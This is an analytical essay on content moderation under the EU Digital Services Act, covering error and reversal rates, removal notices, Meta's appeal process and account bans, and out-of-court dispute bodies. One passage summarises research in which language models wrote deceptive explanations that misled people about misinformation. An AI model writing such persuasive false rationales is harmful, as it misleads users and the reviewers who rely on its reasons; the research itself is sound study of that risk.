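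A change in how accuracy is measured can also look like a change in performance. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Half a year later, using the common template, it reported 91.8%. It is more likely that the two reports measured different things than that TikTok's moderation became worse.

The platforms also set their own definitions of a correct decision, and their averages combine easy cases with hard ones. A system that removes millions of identical spam messages can have a precision of 0.98 and still misjudge one in six quotations of hate speech, the error rate MiniMax had on such quotations in Wang and Song's experiment. The template requires a breakdown by language, which might reveal weak spots, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while TikTok and YouTube reported by country.

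Outside the EU template, companies have even more freedom to choose a denominator that makes their error rate look low. Meta said that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram worldwide. In its report for that quarter, Meta put all removals for policy violations at less than 1% of content. If the figures were exactly 0.1% and 1%, one removal in ten would have been a mistake. Both are upper limits, so the real proportion could be higher or lower. For the fourth quarter, Meta reported a consistent rate of mistakes, except that the number of false positives rose by more than 100%.

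TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and later reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos amount to 4.8% of removals but only about 0.02% of uploads, so the reinstatement rate depends heavily on which total is used as the denominator.

More and more of these decisions are automated. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

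### Complaints and reversals

In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the DSA began to apply, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The reports for the second half of 2025 allow a comparison between platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, compiles their complaint figures.

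| Platform, second half of 2025 | Internal complaints | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 7.1 million |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% | 3.5 million |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 0.7 million |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% | 2.0 million |

Across all the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39.1%) led to a reversal. This total includes online shops, which reversed contested decisions much more often than these four platforms did. SHEIN reversed 93.5% and Amazon 67.1%, perhaps because a seller can often settle the matter with a document or a corrected listing. The total excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Including those complaints would put the overall reversal rate between 28%, if none succeeded, and 56%, if all did.

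YouTube's low reversal rate may mean that its first decisions are better than TikTok's, or that its reviewers are less willing to change them. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, more than twice the number of decisions it reversed. Many frivolous complaints would lower the reversal rate, but the threat of suspension might also discourage people with a good case.

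These complaints cover more than wrongful removals. Article 20 also lets people complain when a platform leaves up something they reported, and other complaints concern suspended accounts or lost income. A reversal may therefore mean that the platform took down a post it had first allowed.

### How to read a reversal rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month. Users appeal 5% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of the appealed removals. The 50,000 appeals lead to 15,000 reversals. If those reversals were right, at least 1.5% of all removals were wrong.

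A headline could call this platform wrong 30% of the time, and its press office could say 1.5%. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has looked again at the 950,000 removals that users didn't appeal. The full error rate is

E = ar + a(1 − r)u + (1 − a)n,

where a is the share of removals that users appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. The two unknowns are u, the share of rejected appeals that should have succeeded, and n, the error rate among removals that nobody appealed. If the platform rejected no appeal wrongly, so that u is 0, the total depends on n alone.

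| Error rate among removals nobody appealed | Wrong removals | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 24,500 | 2.45% |
| 5% | 62,500 | 6.25% |
| 10% | 110,000 | 11% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% |

The other assumptions matter much less. If the platform should have accepted a tenth of the 35,000 appeals it rejected, the total rises by 0.35 percentage points. If a fifth of its reversals were mistaken, the known errors fall from 1.5% to 1.2%.

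n is probably below 30%, because spammers and people who knowingly broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But it is unlikely to be 0, because some people never see the notice, some don't think one post is worth the trouble, and others can't work out what they did wrong. Mara might read "hate speech", assume that the platform forbids the word in any context, and give up. Her removal would then count among the 950,000 and look like a correct decision.

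Better notices could therefore raise or lower a platform's reversal rate even if its moderation stayed the same. Suppose clearer reasons doubled the number of appeals from 50,000 to 100,000, and the share that succeeded fell from 30% to 25%. The platform would correct 10,000 more mistakes despite its lower reversal rate.

A platform could estimate n by having reviewers recheck a random sample of removals that nobody appealed. If they found 60 mistakes in 2,000 removals, n would be about 3%, give or take 0.7 percentage points, and the total error rate would be about 4.4%. The stated precision figures should serve a similar purpose, since they are supposed to cover all of a system's flags, not just those that users contest. We can compare them with the reversals if we assume that each platform's precision applied to every action it took on its own initiative to enforce its terms.

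| Platform, second half of 2025 | Actions reported | Mistakes implied by stated precision | Decisions reversed after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 6.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 6.2 million | 7.1 million |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 5.9 million | 0.7 million |

Facebook's and YouTube's stated precision implies far more mistakes than were corrected after complaints, as one would expect if many people don't appeal. Instagram and TikTok reversed more decisions than their stated precision implies were wrong. Some of these extra reversals may come from complaints about other kinds of decision, mistakes by human moderators (whom the precision figures don't cover), or lenient reviewers. The stated precision may also be too high. Either way, it would be unwise to tell an Instagram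 user that only 3% of removals are mistakes.

Reversals also can't show whether the platform gave the real reason for a removal. It could restore Mara's post after telling her the real reason, or reject her complaint after giving her a false one.

### Is the database worth its cost?

Platforms spend money and staff time filing hundreds of millions of statements, but *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, from ITIF, a technology policy think tank sceptical of much EU regulation, argues that the transparency rules fail to provide meaningful insight into moderation. It examined statements from a single day, 31 July 2024, and found that many platforms had chosen the category "scope of platform service", which can cover anything from nudity to an unsupported language. The category "illegal or harmful speech" combines content that the law forbids with content that a platform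 merely dislikes.

Critics can also use later audits to argue for closing the database. Trujillo and colleagues found it generally less complete and less consistent than the transparency reports. If the reports are better and much shorter, the Commission could keep only the reports.

But a report contains only totals, and outsiders need individual records to test them. Esser and Spanakis could count TikTok's repeated texts only because TikTok had filed each statement. Comparing the reports with the filed statements also showed that X had reported 20.87 million actions without filing statements for them, and that Meta described its automation differently in each source. Filing statements probably adds only a modest cost for a platform that complies with Article 17, since it must write one for the user anyway. But none of these audits measured that cost, so nobody can say with confidence that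 the benefits exceed it.

ITIF wants to keep the database but give it clearer categories and more information. These changes would make the totals more useful, but no one can tell whether a reason fits a particular post without seeing the post. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, propose that regulators and approved researchers use their access rights under Article 40 of the DSA to obtain the moderated content, reconstruct the statement each item should have received, and compare it with the one the platform filed.

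## Can users understand a removal and argue against it?

Even a complete statement of reasons may not help the person who receives it. Researchers have studied how explanations affect users by surveying people after a removal, following what they posted later, and running experiments with invented cases. Most of these studies measure whether users consider a decision fair or obey the rules afterwards. They rarely measure whether an explanation helps someone with a good case win an appeal, which is what matters most to Mara.

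### What explanations do for users

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and be willing to post again. But moderators choose when to explain and may do so more often in clear cases, so the explanation might not have caused the difference.

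In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied user behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that want to automate their notices.

Fewer removals later don't show that the first one was right, though. Suppose a platform forbids slurs but allows users to quote them, and it removes a post in which Mara quoted one. She reads the explanation, "Our rules forbid slurs," and never quotes one again. Her later posts stay up, so by this measure the explanation worked, even though it taught her a stricter rule than the platform's.

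An explanation may increase users' trust even if it has no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small and wasn't about moderation, but it's a reason not to judge removal notices by how satisfied users are with them.

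In the best-known experiment on appeals, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several appeal designs with no appeal. None of the designs made participants rate the automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues later ran an experiment with 267 people and an invented loan decision, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), and found that being able to contest a decision did make the procedure seem fairer. The results may differ because people expect more from a bank's appeal process than from Facebook's.

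The written responses from Vaccaro and colleagues' participants are more useful here than their ratings. Participants disputed the decision, but they also objected to automation, the platform's inconsistency and content moderation in general. These objections may be fair, but they don't give a reviewer a reason to restore a particular post. Users have little else to write about when they know only that "our systems" removed a post for "hate speech".

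### Explanations written by models

A language model can write an explanation for every post, and readers tend to find these explanations convincing. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 explain both hateful and harmless texts and asked 2,400 people to assess the explanations. The respondents rated them highly for fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and logic, but the persuasiveness could also lead people to misjudge whether a text was hateful. There is little reason to think that newer models write less persuasively.

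More recent experiments outside moderation have had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

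Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that a model had written to deceive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, they collected 11,780 judgments of news headlines from 589 people. A false verdict with a deceptive explanation misled participants more than the false verdict alone, but participants found explanations with obvious logical flaws less credible. When an LLM moderator makes a mistake, its explanation isn't written to deceive, so the effect may be weaker in moderation.

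Readers may notice some bad explanations, as the annotators in *Explain the Flag* did, but those annotators did not have to make a decision themselves.

No one in these experiments read an explanation of why a platform had removed their own post. Users have an advantage over other readers of their posts because they know what they meant. A fluent explanation is unlikely to persuade Mara that she approved of the insult, but it could still persuade her that her tone was the problem.

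### When a reviewer reads the rationale

Platforms can also show the rationale to the employee who handles the complaint, mainly to speed up the review. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested this with professional moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024). Generic explanations didn't speed up the moderators, who often ignored them. Structured explanations, which connect parts of a post to parts of the policy, cut decision times by 7.4%, or about two seconds on a 30-second review.

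Evidence that explanations make reviewers more accurate is harder to find. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick gave people an unreliable model's verdicts on social media posts and showed some participants which words had influenced it. The explanations made the task less tiring but had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

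The two results conflict on whether explanations increase agreement, and the tasks differ too much to resolve the conflict. Neither result suggests that reviewers who read the rationale catch more of the model's mistakes.

The danger is greater in appeals than in first reviews, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. Suppose a reviewer working without a rationale is right 85% of the time. With one, the reviewer is right in 95% of cases where the model was right, but in only 65% of cases where it was wrong. If w is the share of wrong verdicts among the cases under review, the reviewer's accuracy with the rationale is

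0.95(1 − w) + 0.65w = 0.95 − 0.30w.

| Wrong verdicts among the cases reviewed | Accuracy without the rationale | Accuracy with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 85% | 93.8% |
| 30% | 85% | 86.0% |
| 46% | 85% | 81.2% |

The accuracy figures are invented, but the shares of wrong verdicts are realistic. Facebook's stated precision implies that about 4% of its flags are wrong, while Facebook reversed about 30% of contested decisions and TikTok about 46%. With the invented accuracy figures, the rationale makes the reviewer less accurate overall once more than a third of the verdicts are wrong. It hurts users whose posts were wrongly removed whatever that share is, because the reviewer would restore 65 of every 100 such posts with the rationale and 85 without it.

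A platform could reduce this effect by showing reviewers the rationale only after they have read the post and the complaint and recorded a provisional decision. This would use up some of the time the rationale was supposed to save.

### Meta's appeals without arguments

A reviewer can weigh Mara's argument only if she can send it. The European Commission concluded that Facebook and Instagram users often had no way to send one.

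The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times. On 24 October 2025, it announced its preliminary view that Meta didn't allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, the complaint system didn't let users explain why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence (*Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). For example, they couldn't attach a document to prove that a Facebook page belonged to them, according to Ströbele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, netzpolitik.org, 2026).

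Without an explanation, a user who appeals can only ask the platform to decide again. The second reviewer, human or automated, gets the same post and the same rules as the first, and may well make the same mistake.

Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. A senior EU official said the case was also about free speech and "moderation that has gone too far". The finding was preliminary, and the Commission never issued a final decision that Meta had violated the DSA. Instead, Meta offered the commitments that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to implement them, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

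Meta promised to give users who appeal a text box to explain their complaint and to let them attach up to three files. The Brussels Times adds, in *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), that this applies to demoted posts as well as removed ones.

If Mara's platform were Facebook, the text box would be an improvement, since she could write that she was quoting the man to condemn him. But the published commitments don't require Meta to make its notices more specific, so she might still have to guess what to put in the box. They also don't specify who will read what she writes. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the organisation Repro Uncensored, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

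The Commission told netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case didn't mean Meta complied with every relevant provision. It could open new proceedings, but it currently has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint system.

### The account bans of 2026

In 2026, journalists in several countries reported on people who had lost their Facebook or Instagram accounts and couldn't find out why. These cases differ from Mara's because a ban can be based on many posts, on someone's behaviour or on a linked account, so the user may learn nothing from rereading a single post.

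Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." The New York Times reported the case in July, and Constantin (2026) summarises it in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*.

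Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When Soza Martínez clicked the link to object, he read that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

Foran (2026) reports in *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn't know why* that Laetitia Van Ruymbeke lost an Instagram account she had used for 16 years. Meta said she had posted something against its guidelines, but nobody could tell her what. An email signed "Meta Pro Team" told her that Meta had already acknowledged an error with her account, but that nobody could reopen the review. The email refers to Meta as if it were a separate company, so it may not be a reliable guide to how Meta's process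 works.

Jasmine Ault, also from Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. The Canadian Press reported in *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026) that she could talk only to Meta's AI chatbots, which couldn't solve the problem. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) relays CBC News's report that within minutes of appealing, Ault learned that Meta had closed her case and wouldn't let her appeal again. The only explanation she received was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

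| User | Reason Meta gave | What happened on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Camille Hanson | Fraud and deception | Rejected after a week |
| Fran Soza Martínez | Nothing specific | A message about documents he hadn't sent |
| Laetitia Van Ruymbeke | An unidentified post | No further review |
| Jasmine Ault | "Doesn't follow our rules" | Closed within minutes |

Meta hadn't replied to The Canadian Press when the agency first published its story. According to SmarterArticles, Meta later referred the agency to a blog post about its support services, which mentions the AI support assistant, but didn't respond to CBC. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

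Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If they did, those bans are weak evidence about LLM moderators. But making fewer mistakes doesn't make up for an appeal that can't correct the ones that remain. Roberts's figures, as Constantin reports them, also include neither the total number of mistakes nor the number corrected on appeal.

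Even a specific reason can lead a user to make the wrong argument. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney said her content was family friendly, but hackers had taken over her accounts. If the hackers had posted the material, the stated reason could have been accurate, and she would have needed to prove the hack rather than defend her own posts. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she recovered her accounts only after the New York Times intervened.

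A user may need to know the real cause of a ban to contest it. On 17 October, the day of nationwide protests against President Trump, Instagram disabled the account of the organisers, No Kings, for several hours. Meta apologised. *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesman, Meta's AI system had detected unusually high activity and flagged the account as a suspected bot. *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Meta traced the ban to a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both explanations could be true if the tool produced the activity that looked automated. The organisers weren't satisfied and accused Meta of censorship. Without Meta's explanation, they might have defended the politics of their posts, even though the useful evidence would have been who was running the account and with what software.

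Nobody can estimate an error rate from these stories, because journalists choose striking cases and depend largely on what users tell them, and some banned users will have broken the rules. But there are signs that the problem is more widespread. Repro Uncensored told Ströbele Romero that it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in the EU. According to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), the German regulator responsible for the DSA received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and opened 26 administrative proceedings. The most common complaints were about restrictions on accounts and services without adequate reasons. These figures count only complaints, so they leave out people who had no trouble with a platform.

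### What human involvement amounts to

Under the DSA, a platform can't leave the decision on an internal complaint to automation alone. According to Ströbele Romero, Meta said in March that people would play a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin writes that Meta's March plans gave AI more power to handle appeals too. Both accounts could be true if AI sorts the appeals, or rejects some, before a person sees the rest. Meta didn't answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, and how an appeal could work if the same system imposed the ban and judged the appeal.

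Users can't tell whether a person or an automated system handled their case. Ault's case closed within minutes, which suggests automation, but a hurried employee could also have closed it. A technology analyst told Foran that no humans take part in the process, but offered no evidence. The DSA's rule on human involvement doesn't protect users in Toronto, so their experience wouldn't prove a breach even if the process were fully automated. The cases from Portugal and Germany raise the question of a breach more directly.

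The number of complaints limits how much time reviewers can spend on each. Instagram and Facebook together received about 15.3 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025. Two minutes on each would take 510,000 hours, or about 600 full-time reviewers working for those six months. At ten seconds each, about 50 reviewers would be enough. In both cases Meta could say that a person had reviewed every complaint. But ten seconds is hardly enough to read a complaint and open three attachments, so the new text box will help users only if Meta also gives its reviewers more time.

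The person handling an appeal also needs the authority to change the result. Ann Austin, founder of the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for Meta Verified, which promises access to human support, solely to reach someone about her disabled account. Ströbele Romero reports that she spoke to a person once, who couldn't help her. Meta later disabled the account permanently.

Handing the second look to an LLM wouldn't solve this, because a model asked to reconsider may give in merely because the user disagrees.

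### What Mara needs to know

Mara's best argument is short, but she can make it only if she knows why her content was removed. Her appeal would probably depend on the information in the notice.

| What the notice tells her | What she would probably write | Would it help a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Hate speech" | "I'm not a racist." | Hardly, since it doesn't mention the quotation |
| The slur broke rule 4.2 | "I was only repeating what he said." | Partly, since rule 4.5 requires condemnation too |
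| The slur broke rule 4.2, and rule 4.5 has an exception | "I quoted him to condemn it. See my last sentence." | Yes |
| She didn't make her disapproval clear | "I thought it was obvious that I disapproved." | Somewhat, though it starts from a false reason |

These appeals are guesses, and an experiment could check them. Researchers could pair wrongly removed posts with different notices, ask people to write appeals, and have reviewers decide the appeals without seeing the notices. The share of posts restored under each notice would measure how useful it was, which ratings of fairness and trust can't do. The experiment should also include posts that did break the rules, because a notice that helped people win appeals even when the removal was correct would be no use to the platform.

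Mara doesn't need the classifier's score, the threshold or the model's name, because her three sentences contain everything a reviewer needs to apply rule 4.5. She could win even if she never learned why the model had flagged them. She should know whether a person has already looked at the post, so she can decide how much of its context to explain. She has little use for attachments, except perhaps a screenshot of the rule. For Athenia Rodney and the organisers of No Kings, however, the relevant facts were in login records and account activity, and they couldn't know which of these to send until Meta told them what its systems had reacted to.

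## What do reviewers outside the platform find?

If Mara's platform rejects her complaint, or she skips that step, she can ask a dispute settlement body to review the removal, but its decision won't bind the platform. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) counted eleven of these bodies in September (*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). Much of the published data comes from one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. Ireland's media regulator certified it (Irish Legal News, *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*), and it covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube and Google Maps. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*).

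### How a case proceeds

Suppose the Centre covers Mara's platform. She fills in a form for free within six months of the removal. The Centre first checks whether her dispute is eligible. It rejects disputes about illegal content, impersonation, hacked accounts and copyright, and forms with too little information. Mara's case qualifies because her platform relied on its own hate speech rules.

The Centre then asks the platform for the post and gives it 30 days to reply. Reviewers can open the link to a post that is still online, but not to one that has been removed. If the platform doesn't send a removed post, the Centre may issue a default decision, which is in the user's favour even though nobody at the Centre has seen the post.

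If the platform sends the post, reviewers decide, "with reference to human rights", whether the removal followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions. In Mara's case they would apply rule 4.5 as well as rule 4.2. The average case took 65 days in the year to March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre has since shortened the average by two weeks.

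User Rights, a body in Berlin that specialises in social media, starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice.

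None of this requires the reviewers to know how the model reached its decision. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the content and sometimes for "other information pertinent to a dispute", but it doesn't list the model's rationale, score or instructions. Its reviewers judge the post afresh, which protects Mara from a reviewer who would defer to a fluent but mistaken rationale. However, they also couldn't tell if the account of the model's decision in her notice was false.

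### Disputes, decisions and defaults

In its spring 2026 report, the Centre counted more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions on them. It reviewed the content in only 2,907 of these, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) of the cases it reviewed. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

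The 59% combines three kinds of dispute, and they differ a good deal.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left online | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

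The number of default decisions on suspensions is the total minus the other two types. Almost three-quarters of the decisions after review concerned content that someone wanted the platform to take down, so the 59% mostly measures how often platforms left up posts that broke their rules, which is the opposite of Mara's problem.

Her post belongs in the second row, which covers removals for hate speech. The Centre reviewed 77 of these and overturned 35, or 45%. With so few cases, sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way. The Centre disagreed more often with removals under the rules on restricted goods and services (65 of 100 cases, or 65%) and about equally often with removals for nudity (111 of 229, or 48%).

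Organised groups also affect the totals. Three civil society organisations from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed over content left online, about a third of all its reviewed cases. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of these. The organisations track hate speech professionally and can choose clear examples, so their success rate doesn't show how often platforms misjudge reported posts in general.

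The Centre's next report covers October 2025 to September 2026, so the two periods overlap by six months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which announces the report, gives a total of 43,000 disputes and a 74% overturn rate where the Centre could review the content. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that the Centre initially assessed more than 19,600 disputes as eligible and reviewed the content in nearly 5,000 decisions. The 74% therefore applies to roughly one in nine of the 43,000 disputes.

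Platforms didn't necessarily get worse between the two reports. Scams can't explain most of the rise, although the Centre had only recently begun to accept disputes about them. It found that 86% of more than 1,000 reported scams that platforms had left online broke the rules, but without those cases, the overturn rate for the remaining 4,000 or so would still be around 71%. Groups may have submitted stronger cases, or platforms may have sent the Centre content for a different mix of disputes. The announcement doesn't give a separate rate for removals.

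User Rights reports higher rates than the Centre did in spring, at least when it examines the substance of a case.

| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Ineligible | Almost half | 4,281 (49%) |
| Against the platform, after review of the substance | 59% | 72.1% |
| Against the platform, all concluded cases | 88% | 84.4% |

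The Centre's 88% includes its default decisions. User Rights also decides many cases without the content. Eder and colleagues report that where User Rights expected a platform to supply restricted content, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. The last row therefore measures the platforms' cooperation at least as much as their judgment. Even the 59% and the 72.1% can't be compared fairly, because the two bodies receive different cases from different platforms.

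### When the platform sends nothing

Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of March, but Meta had sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It says they sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send the text of the user's profile instead, which is of little use.

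Google's record is worse. Appeals Centre Europe asked it for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two. The Centre noted some improvement at Meta over the same period.

Platforms may have practical reasons. Eder and colleagues write that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems or compile an account's enforcement history. Austria's dispute settlement body, RTR, reported that a complicated onboarding process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. Hungary's body had technical problems with its main platform's interface throughout 2025.

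These explanations would still leave the platforms' notices hard to verify. A platform that can't find the post that led to a suspension can't easily show that the facts in its statement of reasons were right, and if it can find the post but doesn't send it, an outside reviewer can't check those facts.

A default decision isn't much of a victory for the user either. If Mara received one, she could tell her platform only that it had failed to send her post, not that an independent reviewer had read the post and found that rule 4.5 protected it. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from users frustrated by this, but its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, stopped short of calling the platforms systematically non-compliant with the DSA, according to Courthouse News.

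### A photograph on Facebook

In one case where the platform cooperated, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes asked the Centre in December 2025 to review Facebook's removal of a photo. It showed a naked person with both nipples blurred, in line with Meta's rules. The reviewers examined the picture and overturned the removal. They recommended that Meta restore the photo but show it only to users over 18, as its policy on adult nudity provides. Meta did so in March 2026.

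The decision shows that the rules allowed the photo, but not why Facebook removed it. A classifier might have flagged the amount of bare skin without accounting for the blurring. An LLM moderator might have detected the blurring but applied the wrong rule, or a person might have made the mistake. The reviewers didn't need to know which of these happened, because the photo complied with the policy regardless.

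### Correct removals and faithful reasons

Suppose a dispute settlement body reviews 100 removals of posts that contain a slur, and overturns 52 because the users were quoting the slur to condemn it. Suppose also that the slur alone caused the model's verdict in all 100 cases. The notice "Your post contains a slur" would then be faithful in every case, and "You didn't make your disapproval clear" would be unfaithful in every case. The body would overturn the same 52 removals whichever notice the users received, because it compares the posts with the rules, not with the model's behaviour.

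A review can sometimes expose a false statement about the post. If Facebook had told the photographer that the picture showed uncovered nipples, the reviewers would have seen that it didn't. But they still wouldn't know whether the notice gave the model's actual reason, because the model might have mistaken the blurred areas for nipples. In that case, the notice would accurately report the model's error.

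Overturn rates show that many contested removals were probably wrong. The Centre's reviewers applied the platforms' own rules and had the actual posts, unlike researchers working from the DSA Transparency Database. If the reviewers disagree with about half of the removals they can examine, a user with a good argument has reason to contest one. The rate can't be applied to undisputed removals, for the same reason that the reversal rate for internal complaints can't. Some of the disagreement may come from vague rules, which two careful reviewers could interpret differently.

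### What the reviewers say about notices and automation

The dispute settlement bodies have criticised notices mainly for omitting information about redress. Appeals Centre Europe wants platforms to mention these bodies in statements of reasons, in their internal appeals and on a dedicated web page. It says platforms have made no progress. In July 2025, a network of the bodies asked TikTok to improve its information for users. TikTok replied in August that it expected to make changes by the end of the year. The Centre asked again in December and got no answer.

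Platforms can be as vague with reviewers as they are with users. According to Eder and colleagues, CEAH, another dispute settlement body, complained that some platforms sent it only brief, standardised or abstract submissions, and that poor cooperation weakened the factual basis for its decisions. If Mara's platform gave such a body only the words "hate speech", the reviewers would know no more than Mara does about what the platform objected to, though they would at least have the rulebook and some practice in applying it.

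Appeals Centre Europe says its November case studies include satire that automated systems removed. It has also found content that was wrongly left up. Most disputes from the Slovak organisation digiQ concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all, and the Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases where it reviewed the content. These examples show that automated moderation makes both kinds of mistake, but not how often. The Centre doesn't separate LLM moderators from older systems.

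Meta's Oversight Board chooses a small number of cases and can question the company about them. In a 2021 decision, it considered an Instagram post from Brazil that raised awareness of breast cancer. The post showed eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. An automated system removed it under the nudity rules, even though those rules made an exception for breast cancer awareness. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case.

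The Board concluded that the system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. A dispute settlement body that receives only the post would have trouble reaching this conclusion, because it concerns the cause of the error as well as the rules. It is still an inference, which someone could check by running the same system on the image with different words. The Board recommended that the company tell users which specific rule they had broken and whether automation had made the decision, and that it let them appeal automated removals under the nudity rules to a person.

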